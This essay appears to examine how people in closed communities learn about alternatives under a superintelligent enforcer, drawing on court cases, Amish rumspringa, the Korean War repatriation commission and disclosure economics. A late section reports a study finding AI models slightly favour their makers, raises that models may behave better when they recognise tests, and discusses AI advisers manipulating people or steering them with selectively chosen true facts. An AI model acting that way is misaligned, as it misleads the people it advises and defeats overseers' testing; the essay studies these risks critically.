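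Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, denied that the books merely exposed children to an idea. He argued that *Uncle Bobby's Wedding*, for example, presents same-sex marriage as something to celebrate. The board had also suggested that if a child said someone born a girl can't be a boy, the teacher could call the comment hurtful. Alito wrote that courts should consider the children's age, and whether a school presents its material neutrally or in a way hostile to religion and designed to make pupils conform. But he also wrote that even a lesson described as exposure is unacceptable if it substantially interferes with a child's religious development or poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs the parents want to instil.

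Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in her dissent that this was "exposure by another name". She noted that the board's policy was not to ask any pupil to change how they felt, and that the majority had left out the opening words, "That's weird", of the child's remark in the board's guidance. She objected more broadly that the test has no limit, because most children's books carry some message. A picture book about female scientists and astronauts, for example, could undermine what some parents teach about women. The court had also ordered notice and opt-outs whenever teachers used the books in any way, which would include reading one aloud without comment.

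Sotomayor is right that the distinction between exposure and advocacy had little effect on the court's order. But the distinction is sound, and an enforcer would need it. Telling Mara at 12 that some communities share their property, and that she may join one when she grows up, is different from reading her a story in which everyone cheers for the girl who leaves.

Neither opinion depended on what the children wanted. Verfassungsblog's *Silencing Children’s Rights* (2025) criticises the majority for expanding parents' rights without concern for children's, much as Douglas had criticised his colleagues in 1972. Uddin's *When inclusion becomes compulsion* (2025) defends the ruling on the grounds that schools must pair inclusion with choice, although the choice the ruling protects belongs to the parents.

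Courts have since had to decide how far *Mahmoud* reaches. A federal judge in Massachusetts let a father withdraw his son from kindergarten lessons on gay and transgender themes. In February 2026 the same judge refused to extend this to two books about gender stereotypes because they didn't contradict the beliefs the father had described, according to Fox News' *Massachusetts judge rules father can’t opt 5-year-old son out of kindergarten books*. In June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Amish parents who objected to vaccine requirements in schools. WKBW's *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case* quotes the court's finding that the burden on them might be serious but was not the kind of interference with a child's religious development at issue in *Yoder* or *Mahmoud*.

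Another ruling concerned what parents may find out about their children. California's policies kept schools from telling parents about a child's gender identity at school unless the child consented. In an interim decision in March 2026, the Supreme Court sided with parents who objected (Walsh 2026, *Supreme Court Backs Parents in School Gender Disclosure Fight*). If a framework for utopia gave parents a similar right, Mara's parents could be entitled to know that she had asked the superintelligence about leaving, and many children in her position would then not dare to ask.

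If parents could also withdraw their children from UniGov's compulsory class, the children who most needed it would probably be the first to miss it. American law leaves room for refusing such withdrawals, since a government may burden religion if it has a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it. A framework for utopia depends on the right to leave, so the enforcer has a compelling interest in ensuring that every child hears about that right. This interest would justify telling children that other communities exist and how to reach them, but not a course in critical thinking of the kind Judge Kennedy had in mind.

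### How an even-handed lesson can change a faith

Even a short, fair lesson might harm the community. *He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out* (Stolzenberg, 1993) starts from *Mozert* and argues that even-handedness can itself threaten a religious way of life. Suppose a girl's parents teach her, as a simple fact, that God made the world in six days. At school she learns that this is what her family believes, and that other families believe other things. Nobody tells her that her parents are wrong, but she now holds the belief as an opinion, which she can compare with others and keep or discard. In a tradition that demands submission to revealed truth, that is already a different kind of faith. The habit of standing back from one's beliefs also comes from liberal thought, so a school that teaches it draws children into a rival tradition while appearing to take no side.

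This argument is a problem for both sides in *Mahmoud*. The dissenters held that exposure alone doesn't restrict anyone's religion, while the majority treated neutral presentation as less of a threat than celebration. If Stolzenberg is right, a calm survey of the world's religions may weaken a child's faith more than a storybook wedding, which her parents can simply tell her is wrong. A superintelligent teacher that was courteous about every faith and knew them all thoroughly might weaken it the most. It would treat every community by the same rule, yet fewer people would stay in some of them.

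But the harm Stolzenberg identifies in teaching children about other ways of life depends on what the children are asked to do. In a separate opinion in *Mozert*, one judge disputed that the families objected to every contact with a contrary idea. Many religions have long taught their children about outsiders, usually as people in error. Mara's elders could likewise tell her how other communities live, explain why they think those communities are mistaken, and add that she may join one if she wants to. The lesson would be slanted, but Mara would know, as Meliha did not, that she had somewhere to go, and nobody would have taught her to look at her faith from the outside.

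### A late look at the outside

The Amish let their young people see something of other ways of life before they commit themselves. Busted Halo's *Almost Amish* traces the custom to a group of Swiss dissenters in the early 1500s, who believed that only adults could meaningfully choose to be baptised. From about 16, Amish teenagers go through rumspringa, or "running around", when parents relax many of the rules. Some wear outsiders' clothes, go to parties or drive cars. They then decide whether to be baptised, and by common estimates at least 85 per cent join the church. Mazie emphasises that the Amish accept only express consent, so their children belong to no church at birth. In this respect the Amish treat their young people better than Mara's community, which has never asked her whether she wants to belong.

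It is less clear how much rumspringa teaches them. A 17-year-old who left school at 14 and still lives with her parents mostly sees outsiders enjoying themselves. She doesn't find out what it takes to train as a nurse, or how lonely her first winter in a city would be. If all she knows of the outside is noise and drink, she may even think too little of it. Mazie concludes from the Amish case that the option to leave is a deeply flawed test of whether a liberal society should accommodate a minority. By contrast, the economist Bryan Caplan argues in a 2010 Econlib post that an Amish girl who marries an Amish boy knows what she is getting into, and that her consent is meaningful despite her upbringing.

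Caplan is right that an Amish woman who chooses baptism knows the life she is accepting, since she grew up in it. She knows far less about what she is giving up. By Millum and Bromwich's reasoning about clinical trials, she may still understand enough to give her church permission to hold her to its rules. But the high rate of baptism is poor evidence that Amish life suits the people who choose it.

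The best feature of rumspringa is that it comes before baptism, when someone can leave and usually keep in touch with her family. If she leaves after baptism, she may be shunned. An enforcer should also make sure that people hear about their alternatives before they take vows, marry or have children, because the same facts are much less useful once they are so hard to act on.

### Suing over a childhood

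Some people learn what they missed only after they have left. Yochonon Lowen and Clara Wasserstein grew up among the Tash Hasidim near Montreal, one of the most insular Hasidic communities in North America, according to The Forward's *Quebec court rejects ex-Hasidic couple’s suit over lack of secular education*. They attended its schools in the 1980s and early 1990s and left in 2010. CKPG Today's *Ex-Hasidic couple lose case against Quebec government over inadequate education* (2020) reports that Lowen testified that when he graduated, he had never heard of science and could not read or write English or French.

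In May 2016 the couple asked a Quebec court to declare that the community's schools were operating illegally. TJL's *Illegal hasidic schools*, a page by the couple's lawyers, lists the provincial government, a school board, several Hasidic schools and organisations, and a rabbi among those the couple took to court. The couple alleged that the schools had no licences and did not teach the compulsory curriculum.

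Justice Martin Castonguay dismissed the case in December 2020. He acknowledged past problems but concluded that Quebec had already dealt with them, partly through a programme in which Hasidic parents register their children as homeschoolers and the children receive additional secular education. According to Bucher (2020), the judge thought courts should use such declarations to resolve "real and current" problems. The couple decided not to appeal.

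By the time someone has grown up, left and understood what she lacked, her old school may well have changed, and a court that looks only at current problems will not help her. A claim for compensation would avoid this problem, and the prospect of paying might lead communities to teach their children more. An enforcer could also provide the missing education, along with somewhere to live while she catches up. Unlike a compulsory class, a lawsuit leaves contented people like Fatima alone. It begins with a complaint from someone who knows what the upbringing was like, so no official has to decide in advance which upbringings are harmful.

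The disadvantage is that only people who know enough to complain can sue, and Meliha doesn't know that people live differently elsewhere. A compulsory class would reach her, but it would also reach Fatima and involve the enforcer in every child's upbringing. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* suggests a way to limit that involvement. Schools could aim to give pupils a reasonable ability to leave when they find membership too painful, without trying to turn them into rational choosers of their beliefs. Ben-Porath would direct policy at adults instead of children. That makes sense for help with jobs and housing, but adults can't ask for help they have never heard of.

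The two remedies work best together. The enforcer could require a short lesson in the early teens and again when a person comes of age, and the community could add its own commentary. Anyone whose schooling had left her unable to use the lesson could then claim the education she had missed. A superintelligence could translate for people in Lowen's position, so they would suffer less from not knowing English or French. Never having heard of science would be harder to remedy, because people rarely ask about things they don't know exist.

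### Adults who would rather not know

Suppose Mara has had these lessons, visited the commune and come home. At 25 she finds that thinking about other lives disturbs her prayers, so she asks the superintelligence never to mention another community to her again.

There are good reasons to respect Mara's request not to be told. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, decline the test that shows whether they will develop it, and doctors accept their decision. David Sobel's Amish example suggests that some lives are available only to people who aren't constantly aware of the alternatives. If the enforcer insisted on telling her anyway, it would treat her as a pupil for the rest of her life.

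Mara can validly refuse information without knowing what it is, just as people can decline the Huntington's test. They know what kind of news they are refusing and why it might matter. Mara likewise knows that there are many other communities, that she might prefer one of them, and how to ask about them if she changes her mind. Someone who had never heard of other communities could not meaningfully ask not to be told about them. For this reason, children can't validly choose ignorance, and their parents can't choose it for them.

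It is harder to say whether Mara could make the request permanent. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody may sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that justifies leaving such decisions to him. Mara's request is much milder, since she could still leave at any time, but it would keep her from learning many of the reasons she might have to leave. At 50, with her children grown up and harsher elders in charge, she might still be bound by a request she made at 25, when her situation was very different.

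Her elders could answer that some of the most valuable things in life require ruling out alternatives for good, and that reviewing a promise every few years weakens it. The Catholic Church's rules for monks and nuns show how to take both concerns seriously. A novice spends at least a year in the community, then takes temporary vows for at least three years before making perpetual ones, and even then she may ask for release. Mara's agreement could work similarly, with short periods at first and longer ones later. She should always be able to reopen it, because renewing it takes only a moment's thought.

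To check that the agreement still holds, the enforcer could ask her, "You asked not to hear about other communities. Do you still want that?" She might learn something from whether and when she is asked, even though the question doesn't describe any other community. Suppose that one member in ten would be happier elsewhere, and that the enforcer asks all of these people but only 5 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 members, it would ask 100 who would be happier elsewhere and 45 who would not. A member who knew this policy and was asked could work out that her chance of being happier elsewhere was 100/145, or about 69 per cent, rather than 10 per cent. The enforcer should therefore ask everyone the same question on fixed dates and in the same words. It should also keep the answers from the elders, since members would be unlikely to answer freely if hesitation could get them expelled.

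The agreement would not cover facts about Mara's own community. If the elders changed one of the rules she accepts by staying, she would still need to hear about it. She could also list exceptions in advance, such as news of a cure for her son's illness. The enforcer should tell her about an emergency she hadn't foreseen only if almost anyone who had made such an agreement would want to be told.

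Sometimes the enforcer can predict that Mara would leave at once if it told her about a particular new community. It should still say nothing, since she accepted that risk when she made the request. If every predicted change of mind were a reason to speak, the agreement would protect only people the information would not have affected. At the next renewal, she may ask whether there is anything she would want to know. The enforcer must then answer honestly, and if the answer is yes, she will find it hard to go back to her prayers as before.

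## Who should tell members about the alternatives?

Someone has to teach the short lesson in the early teens and answer the questions Mara asks at 19. Each of the six likely sources knows something useful but might want something other than the best choice for her.

| Source | What it knows | What it may want | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home community | Life at home in detail, little about elsewhere | To keep most members, and perhaps to lose doubters | Members who know enough to object |
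| Rival communities | Their own way of life | Recruits, or recruits of a certain kind | Competitors and disappointed newcomers |
| Former members | Both lives, as they were at the time | To feel that they were right to leave | Other people who have lived in both places |
| Human-run neutral body | What the communities let it see | To avoid trouble with whoever appoints it | Courts, journalists and the communities |
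| Personal AI adviser | Mara herself, plus whatever others disclose to it | Mara's good, if its makers succeeded | Mara, with difficulty, and other advisers |
| Enforcer | Nearly everything | Perhaps stability, or members for a community of its own | Possibly nobody |

If the enforcer alone told Mara about the alternatives, she would have the best-informed source but the least chance of finding out when it misled her. It would be safer to let recruiters and elders do most of the talking, and to use the enforcer mainly to keep communication channels open and confirm facts. Both groups want something from her, but economists have worked out when people can learn the truth from biased sources.

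### When biased sources are enough

In "Good News and Bad News" (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom analysed a seller who knows how good his product is and a buyer who doesn't. The seller may keep quiet but can't lie, because the buyer can check anything he says. Milgrom showed that the seller ends up revealing what he knows.

Suppose a recruiter for the farming commune knows what share of newcomers from strict religious homes are still content after five years. Mara knows only that the figure is 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, and she considers each equally likely. The argument then goes as follows:

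1. If the recruiter doesn't mention the figure, Mara assumes the average, which is 50.
2. A recruiter whose figure is 70 or 90 would therefore gain by proving it, so he does.
3. Only recruiters with figures of 10, 30 or 50 now stay silent. Mara lowers her estimate to 30, and a recruiter with a figure of 50 gains by speaking.
4. The remaining figures, 10 and 30, average 20, so a recruiter with a figure of 30 speaks too.

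Only a recruiter with the worst figure, 10, has no reason to disclose it, so Mara can assume that a silent recruiter's figure is 10. Economists call this process unravelling. It works with a single recruiter, even if he cares only about filling beds.

It also needs a listener who is suspicious of silence, and real people are often too trusting. In an experiment that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The first players tended to hide low numbers, and the second players guessed too high when they heard nothing.

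In "Relying on the Information of Interested Parties" (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts consider a trusting listener, who believes whatever she can verify and reads nothing into silence. She will still decide as she would with full information if, whenever she is about to decide otherwise, someone who prefers the fully informed decision can prove the missing facts to her. Suppose Mara is about to move to the commune but would stay if she knew that it sends away newcomers who fall ill. Her elders want her to stay, so they tell her. If she is instead about to stay because she thinks leavers can never see their parents again, the recruiter will tell her that the church has changed that rule.

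Several assumptions behind these results fail for Mara. Both results require that she can check what people tell her. She could perhaps check the rule about visits, but she can't check whether she would be lonely at the commune, and in a closed community she may be unable to check the recruiter's figures either.

Unravelling also requires Mara to know which facts exist. If it has never occurred to her that a commune might send sick people away, she won't notice that the recruiter hasn't mentioned it. Competition between sources can make up for this, but only if someone gains from telling her each missing fact. Suppose the best place for her is a small town with a long waiting list and no wish for publicity. The elders, the commune and the town all have reasons not to mention it. Her elders may also be glad to lose a doubter, and if so they won't warn her about the commune. In Scott Alexander's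 archipelago, a community may keep its rivals' messages out altogether.

An enforcer could repair some of these failures without itself describing any community. It could confirm or deny particular claims when Mara asked. It could require every community to answer the same list of questions or openly decline, so she would notice a missing answer. It could hold messages from other communities that she could collect if she wanted. Someone would have to write the list, and economic research on Bayesian persuasion shows that choosing which facts to reveal can change people's decisions without any lies. But outsiders can criticise a public list, while they may never learn what a superintelligence told Mara in private.

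### People who have seen both places

Former members can supply facts that no community wants to advertise. Someone who left Mara's church for the commune ten years ago can tell her what the first winter there was like and whether their mother still writes to them. However, most people who leave a community were less happy there than those who stay, and they have reasons to want to believe that leaving was the right choice.

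Leavers' accounts also depend on how they left and whom they met afterwards. In 1984 the sociologist Stuart Wright reported on 45 people who had voluntarily left controversial new religious movements. About two thirds said they were wiser for the experience, and only 9 per cent said the group had duped or brainwashed them. Trudy Solomon's 1981 survey of former members of the Unification Church found harsher views among those who had been in contact with deprogrammers, who were paid to talk members out of such groups. If Mara heard only from leavers whom the commune had selected, she would get a distorted picture even if each was honest. She should also hear from people who moved to the commune and then came home.

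Refugees face a similar choice when they consider going back to a country they fled. Aid agencies and governments sometimes arrange "go-and-see" visits, in which a few refugees inspect conditions at home and report to the others. To prepare for returns, the governments of Bangladesh and Myanmar arranged for 20 Rohingya refugees to travel from Bangladesh to Myanmar in May 2023 and look at sites that the authorities there had set up for returning refugees. But members of the group came back saying that they would not live in camps again and wanted citizenship before returning.

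Neighbours had more reason to believe the visitors than the officials, because the visitors would also have to live with the consequences. But the hosts choose much of what visitors see, and a delegation of leaders may overlook what matters to a young woman. If Mara's community sent visitors to the commune, the elders could pick one and the members with doubts another.

The political theorist Mollie Gerver interviewed people who had gone from Israel back to South Sudan, some of whom had known little about the dangers awaiting them. In *The Ethics and Practice of Refugee Repatriation* (2018), she draws on these interviews to argue that organisations that help refugees return must disclose the risks and make reasonable efforts to find out what they are. An organisation that doesn't look therefore can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know. The enforcer will fly Mara to the commune, so it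 has a similar duty. It can find things out with almost no effort, so it could hardly ever plead ignorance.

### A neutral commission in Korea

The end of the Korean War was an unusually direct test of a neutral custodian. Thousands of Chinese and North Korean prisoners held by the American-led United Nations Command did not want to go home. The historian David Cheng Chang estimates in *The Hijacked War* that the dispute over them prolonged the war by fifteen months. According to Korean War Online, the Communist side proposed giving the prisoners' home countries six months to "talk to and persuade" them. The two sides settled on ninety days.

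Under the armistice (reproduced by the USC US-China Institute), each side handed over prisoners who refused repatriation to a Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission. India chaired the commission and supplied the guards. The other members were Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Time noted that the negotiators had left the details of the "explanations" to the commission.

The United Nations' *Reports of the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission* (1954) describes the commission's rules for explanation sessions with prisoners. Every prisoner had to attend, and the explainers could ask to see prisoners singly or in groups. A panel with one member from each neutral country supervised each session, while observers from both sides watched but could not interrupt. The explainers could ask questions, but prisoners could refuse to answer. The explainers could also hand out written material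 once the commission or its panel had examined it. Every site had two exits, one for prisoners who chose to go home and one for the rest. Prisoners could also ask to go home at any other time.

Both the rules and the commission's first leaflet drew accusations of bias. The United Nations Command conceded that the leaflet stayed close to the wording of the agreement, but complained that its language and presentation favoured going home. The Swedish and Swiss members replied that the complaint was based on a faulty translation of the Chinese version back into English. The Command also considered compulsory attendance coercive. The commission answered that it did not assume the prisoners wanted to go home or had already made up their minds.

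The ninety days began in late September 1953, but explanations did not start until 15 October, because both sides disliked the sites and the United Nations Command had to build new ones. Korean War Educator reports that Indian guards fired twice into groups of demonstrating prisoners during the delay. On 16 October, the North Korean prisoners refused to leave their compounds. The Indian commander estimated that forcing them out would cause 300 or 400 casualties. The Polish and Czechoslovak members of the commission thought it had to use force, and the Swedish and Swiss members thought it must not. The Indians would not risk so many casualties without unanimous support.

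The commission then offered the explainers Chinese prisoners, who were willing to attend, but the explainers insisted on seeing the Koreans and held no sessions for almost two weeks. A British minister told Parliament on 28 October that 1,000 Chinese had attended and 20 had chosen to go home (Hansard, 1953). In November the explainers demanded that the guards separate prisoners who had attended from those still waiting, as the rules required. The prisoners' leaders refused to let anyone come out on those terms, and sessions stopped again for about a month. In the end the explainers worked on only ten of the ninety days.

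By the time the explanations ended on 23 December, the results were as follows:

| | Held by the United Nations Command | Held by the Communist side |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners handed to the commission | 22,604 | 359 |
| Attended an explanation | 3,190 | 255 |
| Went home after an explanation | 137 | 0 |
| Went home without one | 232 | 8 |

About 4 per cent of the Chinese and North Koreans who attended an explanation changed sides afterwards. According to the United Nations reports, all but two of them asked to go home as soon as they entered the tent, so most had apparently wanted to go home before hearing the explanation and needed a place where they could safely say so. Prisoners who asked without attending an explanation had to do it secretly and in fear for their lives, and the commission listed nine suspected murders in the camp. The commission also intercepted letters that linked the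 prisoners' leaders to a headquarters in Seoul.

One of the two exceptions was visibly afraid and could not decide. The chairman took him away from the explainers and gave him time alone, and he then chose to go home. He testified that fears others had put into his mind had kept him from choosing, and that he felt safer once he was alone.

Results also differed greatly between compounds. In the first compound to attend explanations, 10 of 491 prisoners went home afterward. In one that attended in late December, 56 of 432 did, more than half of all the Chinese prisoners who went home after explanations. Conditions inside a compound may well have mattered more than anything the explainers said.

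In the smaller camp, which held mostly South Koreans, the sessions were quieter. Time's *Korea the Other Side* describes prisoners who bowed and thanked the explainers for coming so far. All of the first 130 refused to go home, and the magazine concluded that their captors had brainwashed them. On 11 December the prisoners insisted on asking their own questions. The explainers refused to continue, and only five of the thirty prisoners brought out that day completed a session.

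The commission's majority could not say that even the prisoners who attended had been completely free from threats. The Swedish and Swiss members thought the prisoners had had opportunities to ask to go home, since 638 eventually did. In January 1954 the commission handed the rest back to the United Nations Command, including, by Chang's count, 14,220 Chinese and 7,574 North Koreans. Seventy Chinese asked to go home during the last two days, which suggests that the earlier procedure had missed people who wanted to leave.

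For Mara, the private tent with two exits is the most useful part of this history. A neutral informant could help her more by letting her say in private that she wants to leave than by describing the commune well. She should also be able to question whoever describes it. The Indian force never had more than 2,818 riflemen to guard its camps, but a superintelligence could easily offer every member a private conversation every day.

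But the commission's weakness was also a safeguard. Its members distrusted one another, watched the same sessions and published their disagreements, so outsiders could compare their accounts. If a single superintelligence gave the explanations, outsiders might have only one account of what happened in the tent.

### Explaining without arguing

A neutral body also has to decide whether to present arguments or only facts. In 1995 Ireland's Supreme Court ruled that the government could not spend public money promoting one side of a referendum. The Referendum Act 1998 created an independent Referendum Commission for each vote. Each commission had to explain the proposal and set out the arguments for and against it in a way that was fair to all interests.

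In June 2001 Irish voters rejected the European Union's Treaty of Nice on a turnout of about 35 per cent. Critics complained that the Referendum Commission's advertisements had confused people by giving each side's arguments equal weight, whatever their quality. That December, parliament removed the commission's duty to present arguments, leaving it to explain proposals and encourage people to vote. Supporters said that parties and campaigners should do the arguing, but the government behind the change also had its own reasons to dislike the old rule, because it had campaigned for the treaty and lost.

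The critics identified a real difficulty. A neutral body that gives every argument equal space makes weak arguments look as good as strong ones, but to divide the space unequally it has to judge which arguments are stronger. Ireland could avoid this choice because campaigners had other ways to reach voters. If the neutral body in Mara's community stopped presenting arguments for leaving, she might never hear any.

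A better model for Mara is the pamphlet that California, Oregon and some other American states send to voters, which includes arguments written by named supporters and opponents. The neutral body could likewise state the basic facts and pass on signed statements from the elders, the commune and people who have left each community. Mara would then know whose opinion she was reading, and the neutral body would not have to pretend to have no opinion.

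### What the enforcer might want

An enforcer could have an interest in Mara's choice even if nobody gave it one. It might prefer that she stay, because departures cause disputes, or that she leave, because her church quarrels with its neighbours and would be easier to manage if it shrank. It may also end up running a community of its own, if it houses people who have left and are catching up on their education. If the housing were comfortable enough, many would stay permanently, and the enforcer would then be competing for members with the communities it describes.

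In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI systems already favour the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 models, three from each company, discuss them. Their 25 standard prompts ranged from asking for a summary to asking whether the user should boycott the company. AI judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 on tone, substance and completeness, without being told which model had written it. Finke and Casper registered the main design in advance and adjusted for differences between models, stories, prompts and judges.

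The study measured partiality on a scale from −1 to 1. A score of 1 would mean that a company's models were always entirely favourable about that company and entirely unfavourable about the others. xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. The study found no evidence of partiality in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

These are small numbers on a scale whose extremes no usable model would approach. In one of the study's more extreme examples, a blog post described a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem. When a user asked how to respond, Claude Opus 4.7 recommended no significant change to the relationship with Anthropic. That advice may be reasonable, but a user who read only that answer could not tell whether the model would have given the same advice about another company. The researchers needed more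 than 4,600 answers from Anthropic's three models to detect the tendency.

The study does not show what causes this tendency. A company might train a model to protect the company's reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for instance by training it on employees' favourable writing about their employer. The model might develop the tendency by itself because its maker's success is useful to it. An enforcer could come to favour its own community in any of these three ways, and in the last two nobody would have intended it.

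The same test would be hard to run on an enforcer. Finke and Casper could tell that a model was being lenient because models from other companies had discussed the same stories. If only one superintelligence described every community, testers would have no comparable answers to check against its own, and could not easily tell whether its praise for its own community was biased or deserved. This is a strong reason to keep several capable informants from different makers. The enforcer might also recognise a test and behave better during it. The newest models in the study tended to be the least partial, which could be because they were better trained or because they recognised the tests.

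The enforcer should at least tell Mara about its interests. Some Claude models did something similar unprompted, and one advised the user to treat its analysis with "appropriate skepticism" because Anthropic had made the model. But disclosure may not protect her much. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the estimators did not discount their advice enough.

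A rule against favoring one's own community would help more. Finke and Casper point out that European law already forbids the largest technology companies from ranking their own services above similar ones from competitors. The simplest way to apply this principle would be to bar the enforcer from running a community and pay others to house people who leave.

### An adviser of her own

A personal adviser, like the advocates in Roko's ELYSIUM proposal, could give Mara much of what the economic models assume people have but she lacks. It would know which figures a recruiter ought to have, ask for them and treat a refusal as a sign that the figures are bad. It could compare the elders' statement with the commune's and find former members whom neither mentioned. Because it would work only for her, she could also tell it things she would never tell the enforcer.

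But everyone else would have an adviser too. Mara's mother badly wants her to stay, so the mother's adviser would have a reason to influence Mara. As Thomas Cederborg warned, a clever enough AI could get round human-made rules against such influence. If the rules forbade advisers to lie to or threaten anyone, the mother's adviser could still suggest that a favourite cousin visit in the week Mara has to decide, and that her mother bring forward a family wedding. Banning these tactics would lead the adviser to find others.

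Roko replied that the rules need not come from humans alone, since AIs could help people negotiate them when the system is set up. He also wanted to keep an advocate from learning that certain people exist, so it couldn't have plans for them. That might work for strangers, but an adviser could hardly advise Mara's mother without knowing about Mara.

Cederborg would rather give each person influence over the goals that other people's AIs adopt about her. Mara could then insist that no other adviser adopt the goal of keeping her at home. Roko objected that this would cause more conflict than giving people control over separate places. Mara's mother also has a legitimate interest in whether she sees her daughter. A narrower rule might satisfy both mother and daughter. The mother's adviser could help her write an honest letter but could not plan around Mara's decision. To enforce this rule, someone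 would have to know what a very capable AI is trying to do. Some researchers hope that weaker AIs can check stronger ones, or that two AIs can expose each other's errors in debate.

Who builds Mara's adviser also matters. If the elders supply it, it may favor their views, and if the enforcer supplies it, she is hearing from the same source twice. Advisers that look independent may also run on copies of one system and have the same biases. She would be better protected if she could choose between advisers from several makers and ask more than one of them about important questions.

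Even a loyal adviser could not give Mara more time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that superintelligent advisers might help people considerably, but that the speed of human brains will still limit good decision-making. Her adviser could collect thousands of pages about the commune in a moment, but she might read only ten before deciding, so the adviser would have to choose which ten.

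## Can true information about communities be neutral?

Mara's adviser could give her ten pages of true statements about the commune and still determine where she lives. Even an honest adviser has to choose which facts to mention, how precisely to state them and what to put first. Each choice can change what a sensible reader concludes, so a rule against lying leaves the adviser with a good deal of power over her decision.

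### Ten true facts

Suppose Mara thinks the commune is as likely as not to suit her better than home, so her odds are 1 to 1. Ten facts about the commune bear on the question, each independent of the others. Five are favourable, and each should double her odds. One might be that newcomers choose their own work, if that is twice as common in communities that would suit her as in those that wouldn't. The other five are unfavourable, and each should halve her odds. An informant that tells her everything leaves her where she started:

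odds = 1 × 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1, or 50 per cent

If the informant tells Mara only the five favourable facts, her odds rise to 2⁵, or 32 to 1, a probability of about 97 per cent. If it tells her only the five unfavourable facts, the probability falls to about 3 per cent. It can also produce values in between by mixing the two kinds. For example, two more favourable facts than unfavourable ones would leave her at 80 per cent. Everything the informant says is true, and Mara reasons correctly from what she hears, except that she assumes nobody chose the facts for their effect on her.

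A sceptical listener would ask why she was told these five facts. If she knows that there are ten, that the informant knows them all, and that it wants her to leave, she can assume that the other five weaken its case. She then halves her odds five times, which brings them back to 1 to 1, much as a recruiter gains nothing by staying silent if his listener is suspicious. But she can correct fully only if she knows how many facts are missing. If she thinks there are seven in total, she halves her odds twice and ends at 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. If she thinks there are only five, she makes no correction and stays at 97 per cent.

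The informant can also make its selection look fair. If it adds two unfavourable facts to the five favourable ones, a trusting listener still ends at 89 per cent and has less reason to be suspicious. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) reaches a similar result in a more general model. The sender's best strategy is roughly to make a possibly inflated claim and back it with the mix of evidence a listener would expect if it were true. The listener cannot verify whether the sender left anything out, or how much it had to choose from.

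People who are shown selected evidence correct for the selection, but not enough. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 414 American students played a game with lettered balls and an urn that was either red or yellow. The letter A was on 45 per cent of the balls in the red urn and 10 per cent of those in the yellow one. One player saw the urn and a random draw of balls, then chose one or three to show to a second player, who guessed the probability that the urn was red. The higher the guess, the more the first player earned.

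When only one ball was drawn and it was an A, the second players guessed 0.82 on average, which is almost exactly right (0.45 divided by 0.55). When the first player had chosen the A from 50 balls, they guessed 0.64. But 50 balls from a yellow urn almost always include an A, so if every first player had shown the best ball available, an A would have provided almost no evidence and the right guess would have been about 0.50. These students also knew how many balls there were, whereas Mara would rarely know how many facts her informant had chosen from.

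Some of the first players refused to mislead anyone. In the version with three balls to show out of 50, about 17 per cent showed their best balls when the urn was red but held back when it was yellow, even though this cost them money. Mara would be lucky to have an informant like that, because even its choice of facts would be good evidence.

Scepticism can't protect listeners from the omission of a kind of fact they don't know exists. In *Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2017), sellers and buyers spent 15 rounds trading a good that varied only in quality. In the sixteenth round the good also had a second attribute, and in some sessions only the sellers knew about it. Full disclosure was rarer in these sessions, as theory predicts, although the difference was only marginally significant. Even people who know about a second attribute may not think hard about why it wasn't disclosed.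 *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) found that listeners did not become more sceptical about an undisclosed attribute when the sender could have revealed two attributes instead of one.

A recruiter has to guess what Mara has never thought about, but a superintelligence that had talked with her for years would know, and could therefore tell which omissions she could not notice.

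### A report that doubles the departures

A listener can end up doing what her informant wants even if she knows exactly how it works. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this with the example of a prosecutor who must honestly report the results of an investigation but may choose what to investigate. To apply the same numbers to Mara, suppose she now thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the commune would suit her better than home, and will leave home if that chance reaches 50 per cent. Suppose also that the informant wants her to go.

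Suppose 100 people are in Mara's position, and the commune would suit 30 of them better. If the informant says nothing, each still thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the commune would suit her better, and nobody leaves. If it truthfully tells each person whether the commune would suit her better, 30 leave.

It can do better with a two-grade rating. It gives the favourable grade to all 30 people whom the commune suits and to 30 of the other 70. The commune suits half of these 60 people, so each of them should now think there is a 50 per cent chance that they would be better off there, and all 60 leave. The other 40 learn that the commune doesn't suit them, and stay.

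The informant can't push the share above 3/7. If *q* is the share of unsuited people who get the favourable grade, then

P(suits her | favourable) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

and this is at least 0.5 only if *q* is no more than 3/7. The same limit applies to any report, because a rational listener's possible beliefs must average out to the belief she started with. Here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The informant can't raise the average, but it can bring as many people as possible exactly to the point where they leave.

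| What the informant does | Share who leave | Share who choose rightly |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0% | 70% |
| Tells each person the full truth | 30% | 100% |
| Gives the two-grade rating | 60% | 70% |

The last column counts people who leave or stay when they should. With the two-grade rating, 30 leave rightly and 40 stay rightly. The informant has used true information to double the number of departures, but the group chooses no better than if it had heard nothing.

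An informant that wanted people to stay could use the same method. If the commune suited 70 people out of 100, full disclosure would keep only 30 at home. If the informant instead gave the grade "better off at home" to those 30 and to slightly fewer than 30 of the others, nearly 60 would stay.

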